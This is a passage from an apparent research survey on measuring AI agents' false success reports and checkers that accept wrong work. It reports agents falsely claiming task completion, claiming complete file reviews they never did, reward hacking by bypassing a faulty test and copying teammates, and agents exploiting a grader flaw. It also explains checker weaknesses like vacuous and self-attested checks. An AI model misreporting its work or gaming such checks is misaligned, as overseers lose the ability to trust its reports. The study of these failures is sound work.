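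The third control was AppWorld, where the labels come from the status field and the classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. It scored 0.95, but every run in that set had failed, so the classifier was separating false successes from failures that the agent had reported as failures. A monitoring system doesn't need a classifier for this, because the status field already shows which is which. The AppWorld score doesn't measure the hard task, which is finding the false reports among runs marked "success".

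### Succeeding without stopping

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of completing the task and then carrying on. Most benchmarks count such a run either as a success, because the final state is right, or as a failure, because the agent never stopped. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores whether the final state is right separately from whether the agent stopped.

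VIGIL has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. In a typical one, the agent must walk to a refrigerator and open it. At each step it sees one first-person image and chooses an action, and nothing tells it whether the last action worked. To finish, it must submit a report such as "success", "fail" or "closed" before its steps run out. A program then compares the report with the hidden state of the simulation. Chen and colleagues define two scores:

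- W is the share of episodes that end with the goal achieved.
- B is the share that end with the goal achieved and a correct report.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and analysed ten in detail. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 1,000, for four of the ten.

| Model | Goal achieved (W) | Achieved and correctly reported (B) | Achieved, but no report | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
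| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL achieved the goal about equally often (40.4% and 39.9%), but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL failed to report in half of the episodes in which it achieved the goal, and mostly kept walking around the house until its steps ran out. When models reported correctly, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal on average, so a longer step limit would probably not have helped much. Chen and colleagues calculated that ending every InternVL episode with an automatic report of "success" would have raised its B score to 29.1%.

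Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, falsely reported success in 650 episodes, and in 88% of those it had made no measurable progress towards the goal. VIGIL can't show whether a model misjudged the scene or reported success just to end the episode.

A high B score doesn't make a model's reports reliable. On the tasks where "success" can be a correct report, the published counts imply that about 43% of Doubao's success reports were true, compared with about 68% of InternVL's. Someone who acts only when the agent reports success would be wrong less often with InternVL, even though it has the lower B score and leaves many finished tasks unreported. A small gap between W and B can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is only 4.1 percentage points, partly because it achieved few goals and so had few to leave unreported.

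Some of the gap comes from answers that don't use the required vocabulary. In one family of tasks, the agent must look at an object and report its state, such as whether a microwave is open or closed. RoboBrain2.5-4B had the object in view in 94.4% of these episodes but scored zero because it answered only "success" or "fail".

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents report badly because they waste steps on actions that don't work. They added two signals after each action, one for trying to touch something too far away and one for walking into an obstacle. Neither signal reveals whether the goal has been achieved. Gemini's W rose by 13.9 percentage points and its B by 13.0, which suggests that it could report success properly once it achieved the goal. InternVL hit obstacles much less often, but its W barely changed and it still failed to report about as often. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports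 fell by 23 percentage points, but its B rose by only 0.9, partly because more episodes ended with no report.

Better feedback about movement didn't fix reporting for every model. The experiment didn't test the effect of also confirming that the goal had been met, as many software tools do when they return a confirmation number. Chen and colleagues left such signals out on purpose, because an agent could report correctly by repeating them. The rates in VIGIL apply to agents in one simulator that have to judge the result for themselves, and may be quite different for an agent that can query a database.

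### Reports about the work done

A coding agent's final message usually describes how it did the work as well as the result. If an agent writes "I reviewed all 221 files and found three problems", a reader will assume that the other files contain nothing serious. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether statements about the extent of a review are true. Its test, OverclaimBench, identifies false reports without scoring the agent's conclusions. An agent can lie or be honest about how many files it read, whether it found every problem or none.

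The test has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Each task involves 100 to 519 files, which together fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested. Smyth and colleagues ran eight proprietary models from 2026, each in its developer's own command-line tool, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. They planned 20 runs per model on each task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

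A file counts as opened if the log of tool calls shows that the agent or its subagents received at least one line found in no other file. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then used the agent's report and the list of unopened files to judge whether the report admitted that files were left unopened, omitted this, or claimed a complete review.

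| Review | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it doesn't mention that the review was incomplete or falsely claims a complete one. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. False claims alone made up 52.8%. This stricter figure excludes reports that only omit the gap, which aren't necessarily false, since an agent may reasonably search for relevant files instead of reading all of them. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

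Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the share missed by agents that opened everything. This is probably because agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Overclaiming is harmful because it hides the incomplete review from the reader. Agents that admitted they hadn't opened everything missed the most defects, partly because such admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. But their readers knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

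Some runs labelled complete don't support the agent's claim either. GPT-5.6-sol had seen only 57% of the lines when it wrote that it had read all 240 proofs, and the generous rule counted this as a complete review.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the work. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. But the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

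Smyth and colleagues think that training may reward agents for appearing to have finished. They didn't test this, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that the o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

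These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding. They developed the tasks mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus, and smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. Five tasks are too few to represent coding work in general. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of incomplete runs, which shows it was consistent but not that a human reader would agree with it.

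### What users and developers report

Outside benchmarks, researchers seldom have a hidden correct state to compare with an agent's report, so they have to rely on what users notice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had misreported the state of its own work. Objections became less frequent over the study period, which ended in April 2026, but the share about false reports grew.

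The 22.58% is a share of complaints, and many sessions contain none or several, so it isn't the share of sessions in which agents misreport. It also leaves out every false report that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without complaining, so the most convincing false reports are the least likely to be counted.

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an agent running GPT-5 for three weeks to operate Windows programs such as Word and Excel. They recorded the screen at each step, which let them check outcomes. Four annotators judged the participants' 1,258 commands. The agent completed 52.5% of them and partly completed another 34.3% (431). In 76 of those 431 (17.6%), it stopped too early, carried on without making progress, or kept repeating an action.

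In one of those runs, the agent created a new Excel sheet, as the user asked, but didn't output the word that ends the loop, so it kept adding sheets and spoiled a correct result. In another case, the agent told a user that Word had no option for custom margins, when it does. A false report of failure like this can make someone give up on a possible task, and neither Advani's definition nor OverclaimBench would cover it.

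Developers have begun to measure false completion claims and to publish the results in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and it acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These second-hand figures come from Anthropic's own test, and the company has since released newer models.

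Improvement on one test of honesty also may not carry over to others. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, in that it more often follows system prompts that ask for false statements. That test measures whether a model makes false statements on request, whereas an agent that falsely claims completion has usually not been asked to do so.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

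Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its OverclaimBench runs, but according to Digital Applied, its rate of dishonest coding summaries was 4.6%. The two figures are compatible because a model can describe its code changes accurately and still exaggerate how much of a large archive it read. The other studies differ just as much in what they count and what they divide by.

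| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | Claim of completion, wrong final state | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status "success", failed tests | Failed runs with a status | 76% |
| Chen and colleagues | Report that contradicts the state | All episodes | About 10% to 70%, by model |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of full review, or gap left out | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
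| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | All objections | 23% |

Using the same denominator would make the two figures only slightly more comparable. As a share of all runs, the τ²-bench figure is 6% and the OverclaimBench figure is 55%, but an agent that processes one refund has far fewer chances to omit something than one that reviews 519 documents. An OverclaimBench run can also count as misleading even when its conclusions are right, while Advani excludes every run that reached the right final state, even if the agent misdescribed how it got there.

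These comparisons can show that an agent's report was false on a particular run, and how often a given agent makes false reports on a given kind of task. They can't establish that the agent intended to deceive anyone. A report that matches the record also doesn't prove that the work was correct, since the record may leave out something the user needed.

To decide how far to trust a "done" message, a team would need to sort its own runs by what the agent reported (success, failure or nothing) and by whether the task was complete. From those six counts it could calculate three figures: α, the share of success reports that are true, and the share of finished tasks on which the agent failed to stop. Most published rates combine or omit some of these counts, so readers usually can't calculate all three.

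## How often checks pass wrong work

An agent's report of its own success is a weak check, but other checkers pass wrong work too. In the bug-fixing example, we assumed a false-accept rate, α, of 0.1. To measure α for a real checker, you need results you already know are wrong.

### Damaging good results on purpose

Bhardwaj and colleagues made such a supply for the checkers in their own catalogue of agent loops:

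1. Take a result that the checker has accepted, such as a finished contract.
2. Damage it in a known way, for example by emptying the file.
3. Label the damaged result as wrong before the checker runs.
4. Run the checker and count how many of the wrong results pass.

The false-accept rate is the number that pass divided by the number damaged.

Some changes do no harm, so each change has to be labelled harmful or harmless before the checker runs. One model in the study changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the invoice as broken, but the checker was right to pass it. Labelling a change harmless whenever the checker passes it would discard every false accept, so every checker would have a false-accept rate of zero.

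If a checker's author writes the bad examples used to test it, they will mostly contain mistakes the author had already thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore used simple programs that alter files without access to any checker, and an automatic test stops the build if one of these programs imports or reads a checker. The programs alter one file at a time, so they can't break a requirement that relates two files. For those requirements, five agent models wrote damaged versions after seeing the loop's purpose but not its checker.

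A checker that rejects everything has an α of zero, so α means little without the false-reject rate, 1 − β. Only correct results can be wrongly rejected, so this rate must be measured on a separate sample of correct results. The programs in the study made 171 damaging changes and 62 harmless ones. The models made 38 changes, all damaging, which left no correct results to reject. The results table therefore marks the false-reject rate for the models' changes as not measured, although the running text gives it as zero.

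The false-reject rate also depends on the sample. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older filter for computer-written patches that kept all 29 correct patches in one set but rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers.

### From 47 defects to none, and then 23.3%

The catalogue has 69 loops for legal, financial, clinical and software tasks, among others. Each has a starting file with a known fault, an instruction to fix it, and a checker, usually a small script. The checkers had passed review and shipped. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 57 of the loops and recorded 47 defects:

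- 20 checkers accepted a damaged result.
- 14 still accepted one after a partial repair.
- 11 reported that they could not run when they should have rejected the result.
- 2 rejected a correct result.

The first version of the measurement missed much of this. It covered only 34 loops, because the software could run only one kind of checker and silently skipped the rest. Of the 233 mechanically changed results, 84 came back as "could not run" and were left out of the count. In all 84 cases the file was empty or malformed, which is a good reason to reject the work. The false-accept rate looked perfect because it excluded these hard cases.

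After repairs to the checkers, none of the 209 damaged results passed, which puts the 95% upper bound on α at 1.8%. But the same damage had guided the repairs, so this result was almost guaranteed. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore froze the checkers and tried a new kind of damage. The earlier damage programs had emptied the whole file or replaced its content with spaces or filler. The new ones kept the structure and removed the content, leaving headings with no text under them or functions that do nothing.

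| | Damage that guided the repairs | Fresh damage, checkers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results that passed | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 |
| False-accept rate (95% interval) | 0% (up to 1.8%) | 23.3% (14.4% to 35.4%) |
| Correct results rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |
| Upper bound on false-reject rate | 5.8% | 9.9% |

Three of the 14 had the same cause. An earlier reading of the code had found that a checker for operations manuals accepted headings with nothing beneath them. Someone fixed that checker but not three similar ones, so a data-processing agreement with clause headings and no clauses still passed. The old damage couldn't reveal this because it removed the headings too.

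The 23.3% is a corrected figure. At first 21 of 67 damaged results passed, but a review found that seven of the 21 weren't wrong, leaving 14 of 60. For example, one loop requires that no test contain a fixed waiting time, and emptying the tests removed the waits, so the result met the requirement. The review as described covered only the results that passed. If some of the 46 rejected results were mislabeled as wrong, they should have been excluded too, and the rate would be somewhat higher. Removing cases because the checker passed them is also a mild form of the shortcut that the method was designed to avoid.

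A checker's false-accept rate depends on the errors it is tested on, so neither column gives a rate that holds for these checkers in general. For a loop, the errors that matter are the ones its own agent makes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and the checker never rejects correct work. If the checker accepts 1.8% of the agent's wrong results, 96% of accepted results are correct, but if it accepts 23.3% of them, only 65% are.

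Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured their own work. The same project produced the loops, the checkers and the programs that did the damage, so any kind of error the team didn't think of would be missing from all three. They call this the strongest threat to their results.

### Vacuity

The most common fault in these checkers was vacuity, meaning a check passes when the thing it checks is absent. In one loop, an agent had to repair a ledger that didn't balance. The checker required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger passes both tests, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but nothing checked whether the agent had done so.

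A vacuous check is unsound because an agent can pass it on the first attempt by deleting the work. The shop's script would have the same fault if it tested that every refund on the order was for $40 and went to the right card, because an order with no refunds would pass.

Reviewers tend to miss this fault because each line of the checker correctly states a requirement. The fault comes from the word "every", since a claim about every member of an empty collection is true.

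A checker can also pass wrong work because its own search misses what it should check. One checker, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched for citations using a pattern built from a list of known law reports, then looked up whatever it found. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it a document citing an invented case in a series that wasn't on the list. The pattern didn't match the citation, so the checker found nothing to verify and passed the document.

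The remedy is to check that the required items exist before testing their properties. The repaired ledger checker keeps a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing, so it also catches an agent that deletes only the problematic ones. A checker that required too many items would reject legitimate work.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute all 47 defects to vacuity, but their own breakdown includes checkers that reject correct work, which is a different fault. Vacuity is still clearly common. They found it in 14 of the tests for their own software, including three security tests that still passed after they had disabled every tool the tests were supposed to inspect. One of the 14 was only hours old, and its author had spent that day fixing the same fault elsewhere.

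### Self-attestation

In the other class, self-attestation, the check is complete and strict, but the party being checked supplies the value it tests. If the shop's script compared the refund amount in the agent's message with $40, it could be exact to the cent and still pass a refund that never happened. The simplest example of self-attestation is an agent's own report that it has completed the task.

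Such a check is unsound because a result that lacks the required property can still supply a value that passes. The difficulty is noticing who controls the value, because code that reads a number from the payment system can look much the same as code that reads it from the agent's output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report three cases of checks passing wrong work, all caused by the software around their checkers. In one, a test of an installer used a stand-in for the operating system that always reported success, although many real systems refuse that kind of installation, so the test passed but the installer failed for users. Wu and colleagues describe an older example from research on automatic repair, in which a patched PHP interpreter was used to help check its own test results.

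Requiring the result to exist doesn't help here. The fix is to take the value from a source the checked party can't control, such as the payment system's record.

Two commercial coding agents found the three cases while auditing code they hadn't written. The cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows what the agents missed, but they do show a limit of the damage method. Because that method alters the work and leaves the checking software alone, even a perfect score on every damaged result would not reveal a self-attested check.

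### Wrong patches that passed the tests

Coding benchmarks give a much larger sample of checkers that other people wrote. SWE-bench gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened. The benchmark checks a patch by running the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a patch can affect.

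That study examined 877 passing patches from three systems. According to Wu and colleagues, 68 of them failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, and generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two correct programs can differ on inputs that nobody specified, so a difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain.

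In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests by having a model write patches that looked right but weren't, then adding tests to catch the ones that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test missed this error because it used only passwords that were already text.

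Stronger tests can also reject good work. Wu and colleagues note that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests depended on details of the developers' fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

The highest rate comes from the newest audit, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, which covers five benchmarks, three of them built to avoid weak tests. A model read each passing patch alongside the task's instructions and wrote tests for requirements that the patch seemed to miss. A new test counted against the patch only if three things held:

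- The benchmark's reference solution passed it.
- The patch failed it.
- A second model agreed that the instructions required the behaviour.

Of 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate across all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

This figure is higher partly because the search targeted each patch, whereas Yu and colleagues wrote one set of tests per task. A patch also counts as wrong if it handles every ordinary input but fails on one odd case. The audit could only lower scores, because it didn't look for correct work among the attempts that had failed.

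The 34.4% is the share of accepted results that are wrong (1 − r), not α. To calculate α, we also need the number of wrong attempts that the tests rejected. If all 4,375 attempts that failed the tests were wrong, α would be 1,545/(1,545 + 4,375), or 26%. It would be higher if some of them were correct.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Maintainers want more from a patch than the right behaviour. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. After an adjustment for their strictness, they would have merged only about half as many patches as passed the tests. The adjustment is large, because they would have merged only 68% of the 47 human patches they also reviewed, all of which the projects had already accepted.

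Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's style. The rejections METR measured therefore reflect both the tests' mistakes and a stricter specification than the one the tests checked. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human developers usually get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

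| Audit | What counted against a passing patch | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | Failed the developers' other tests | 8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Failed strengthened tests | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues | Failed a test written for that patch | 34% |
| METR | A maintainer would not merge it | About half, adjusted |

The table suggests that reviewers find more wrong work among the passes when they inspect it more closely or require more of it. It doesn't show one rate rising over time, because the samples differ in tasks, agents and dates. Wu and colleagues decline to pool such figures for the same reason.

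### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite mistake, checks that reject correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most commonly a test that required some detail of the developers' fix, such as a function name missing from the task description.

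Those tasks were a selected sample, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. The two figures conflict unless they are based on different definitions of "flawed".

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, model-assisted reviewers judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable or too narrowly tested.

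The reviewers disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the model-assisted review. Both reviews closely examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so either figure could be too low.

A false reject does more harm in a loop than on a benchmark, where it only lowers the score. In a loop, the agent must keep changing a correct result until it passes the test or the attempts run out. METR found few such cases in its sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they considered a patch valid for only one of those issues.

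Sometimes the fault lies in the program that reads the test logs, not in the tests or the patch. Wu and colleagues report that one team changed the recorded verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified just by repairing that program.

### When a loop revises until the tests pass

Benchmark tests are normally hidden from the agent, but in a working loop the agent usually sees its test results, and the tests are often written by a model. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks that is closer to a working loop. A model wrote tests for each task, other models wrote patches, and the patches that passed were then checked against the benchmark's hidden tests. The models that wrote the patches then revised them using the visible tests.

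| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the visible tests | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the visible tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision increased the number of accepted patches by 22 for each model. The net increase was eight correct and 14 wrong patches for Claude, and nine correct and 13 wrong for GPT-4o. Patches accepted through revision were therefore much less likely to be correct than those accepted on the first attempt, as in the earlier model where some tasks are harder than others. These figures can't show whether harder tasks explain the difference or whether the models learned to satisfy the visible tests.

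### Cheap verifiers and their blind spots

When no test suite exists, a second model often does the checking. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a common way to save money. A cheap model answers every question, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. They used mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the verifier, so they could count how many wrong answers it accepted. (They write this rate as β; it is α here.)

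With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, α rose from 12% for the smallest answering model (0.5 billion parameters) to 55% for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. Larger models presumably make subtler mistakes, which the same verifier is less likely to catch. An α measured on last year's agent may therefore be too low for this year's. Accepted answers don't necessarily become less reliable, because larger models also make fewer mistakes.

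On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut α from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that the better verifier cancels the savings, but that seems overstated, since a perfect verifier would still have rejected 39%. Most of the expense came from the weak answering model's mistakes. By these figures, GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 15% of the correct answers, which added a smaller expense.

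The next step in such a system is to train the weaker model on the stronger model's corrections, so that it needs fewer of them. But a wrong answer that the verifier accepts never gets corrected, so the training does not directly address the errors the verifier misses. Those errors also don't appear in any figure the verifier produces. When Rajput and colleagues ran this loop on a seven-billion-parameter model, training made the model worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, and the error rates could change differently in another, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

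Other loops also train on the accepted answers, treating them as correct. Rajput and colleagues tested this only in a simulation, where a small classifier chose among ten options and a verifier accepted any answer for inputs in one region.

| Training data | Delivered answers that were wrong at the end |
|---|---|
| No training | 33% |
| Corrected answers only | 25% |
| Corrected answers and accepted answers | 30% |
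| All answers, with a perfect verifier | 0% |

Adding the accepted answers preserved more of the errors, because it taught the classifier to repeat mistakes the verifier had passed. The results were still no worse than with no training, though Rajput and colleagues had thought they could be. In both imperfect loops, the verifier's own estimate of the error rate was about 5%. The sizes of these effects come from the simulation's design and don't carry over to language models.

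Measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong answers requires checking a sample of the accepted answers by other means. Reducing that rate is much harder than measuring it. In the simulation, checking a random 40% of items and adding the errors to the training data lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the checks went to answers the verifier could already judge.

### Agents that aim at the check

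All of these measurements treat errors as accidents. But an agent may try to pass the check rather than do the task, and its errors then concentrate where the check is weak. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how this behaviour spreads. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and their instructions forbade them to bypass it.

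With one OpenAI model, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing a teammate's violation accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule, compared with 2% of the rest. Even when a reviewer rejected nearly every violation in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still copied it. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's accepted violation. Every problem contained a faulty test, so these rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work.

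Vaid's results suggest that one wrong acceptance can make others more likely if agents see each other's accepted work. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that α may also rise from one attempt to the next within a single loop, but they don't yet have enough data to test this.

The value of α can change abruptly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents shared 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The discovery spread through the group, and within 27 minutes the grader had passed answers to all 34 remaining problems. An α measured in the first hour would not have applied to those 34 problems.

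## Verification that can show a halt was correct

An agent may find a new flaw in its checker at any time, so a false-accept rate measured once is not enough to trust the next accepted result. Verification ranges in strength from showing only that a checker passed the result to showing that the result meets a formal specification. Each form depends on an assumption that someone must justify separately.

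### A recorded pass from an outside checker

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove (Theorem 7.1) that if their system marks a run as done, its log contains a pass from a checker for every step. The proof follows the order of events in each attempt:

1. The agent works on the task and can write only to the files assigned to it.
2. The checker examines the result without seeing the agent's messages.
3. The system adds the checker's verdict to the log.
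4. If the verdict is a pass, the system marks the step as done.

Nothing else in the code can mark a step as done, and the pass is logged before the step is marked. No condition in the code reads the agent's claim of success, so the claim has no effect. The argument also covers runs in which a repair reopens a finished step, because it doesn't depend on the order in which steps finish. However, the printed scheduler lets a run end as done even if some steps were skipped. A skipped step has no pass, so the theorem holds as stated only if every step ran.

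An outsider can confirm all this from the log without rerunning anything. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. The last entry, which holds the final verdict, can be changed without breaking a link because no later entry contains its hash. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash. The operator therefore has to copy the last entry's hash to a place that person can't alter, such as a build log that only accepts additions.

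For the lamp refund, an auditor could confirm that the shop's script passed the result, but not that the script was trustworthy. If the script was vacuous, the log would accurately record an undeserved pass. The hashes also can't ensure that an entry is true when the system writes it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found one case of self-attestation, in which the checker that decided a step also filled in the field identifying it. A checker could have given a false identity, and the hashes would then have protected the false entry.

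The theorem requires only that the agent can't write to the checker. It therefore still holds when the same model wrote both the work and the checker, even though the two may share mistakes.

### Requiring a second checker

Suppose the shop worries that its script misses errors, so it adds a model judge and accepts a refund only if both pass it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove (Theorem 10.3) that this can't raise the false-accept rate α, however bad the judge is. Every wrong result that passes both checkers also passes the script, and the number of wrong results submitted doesn't change, so α can only fall or stay the same. Every correct result that the script rejects is still rejected, and the judge may reject more, so the false-reject rate can only rise or stay the same.

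This limits the risk of adding a judge. If hidden text in a wrong result causes the judge to pass it, the result still has to pass the script. The inequalities reverse if a pass from either checker is enough, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine does not allow checkers to be combined that way.

The theorem covers only a single check, though, and a loop that retries can still end up with more wrong acceptances. An example is the earlier bug-fixing loop, with p = 0.3, β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, plus a judge that rejects half of the correct fixes that pass the tests but none of the wrong ones.

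| | Tests alone | Tests and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes that pass a check (α) | 10% | 10% |
| Correct fixes that pass a check (β) | 90% | 45% |
| Runs that accept a wrong fix, cap of three | 14.7% | 17.0% |
| Runs that accept a wrong fix, no cap | 21% | 34% |

The judge reviews only fixes that passed the tests, so it never accepts a wrong fix that the tests would have stopped. But each time it rejects a correct fix, the loop continues and may accept a wrong one later. Adding a second checker makes an accepted result more likely to be correct only if, among results that passed the first checker, the second passes a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones.

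### Checking one answer many times

If a checker's verdicts vary at random, the shop could instead ask it about the same answer several times and take a majority vote. If the checker passes any given answer either at least two-thirds of the time or at most one-third of the time, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* shows that a majority of N independent checks disagrees with the checker's usual verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18). With 83 checks, this is below 1%.

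Taking a majority vote over repeated checks of one answer makes the verdict more reliable, but checking a new answer each time makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass. Suppose the checker has a 30% chance of passing a wrong fix each time it checks one. If it checks the same wrong fix 83 times, the chance that a majority of those checks pass it is less than 1%. If the agent instead submits 83 different wrong fixes and the checker looks at each once, at least one is almost certain to pass.

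The vote reduces random error but not systematic error. If the checker passes a particular wrong refund 90% of the time, running it 83 times makes the wrong verdict nearly certain. The checks must also be independent. If a model returns the same text every time, calls after the first add no information.

### When a pass implies a correct result

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, state when passing implies correctness for teams of agents. Their system, iCORE, records what work remains, who is responsible for it and what evidence supports each change. They prove that every report of acceptance or rejection is correct if four conditions hold:

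- Every recorded claim about the work traces back to logged actions and to evidence that the validator (their word for the checker) accepts.
- The system reports acceptance only when all the required work has passed, and rejection only when all of it has failed.
- The run reaches one of those endings, or evidence shows that something outside it has left it stuck. A report of being stuck makes no claim about the answer.
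- The validator is adequate for this class of tasks. Whatever it certifies as accepted is in fact correct, whatever it certifies as failed deserves rejection, and it can detect every relevant fault in the process.

Software can enforce good record-keeping, but assuming that the validator is adequate comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because it separates record-keeping from adequacy. In the lamp example, the required work is a refund and a message, so the system couldn't report acceptance if the agent never wrote to the customer. But if the validator checks for a $40 entry and doesn't check the card, it isn't adequate for the shop's specification, and a refund to the wrong card would satisfy every condition except adequacy.

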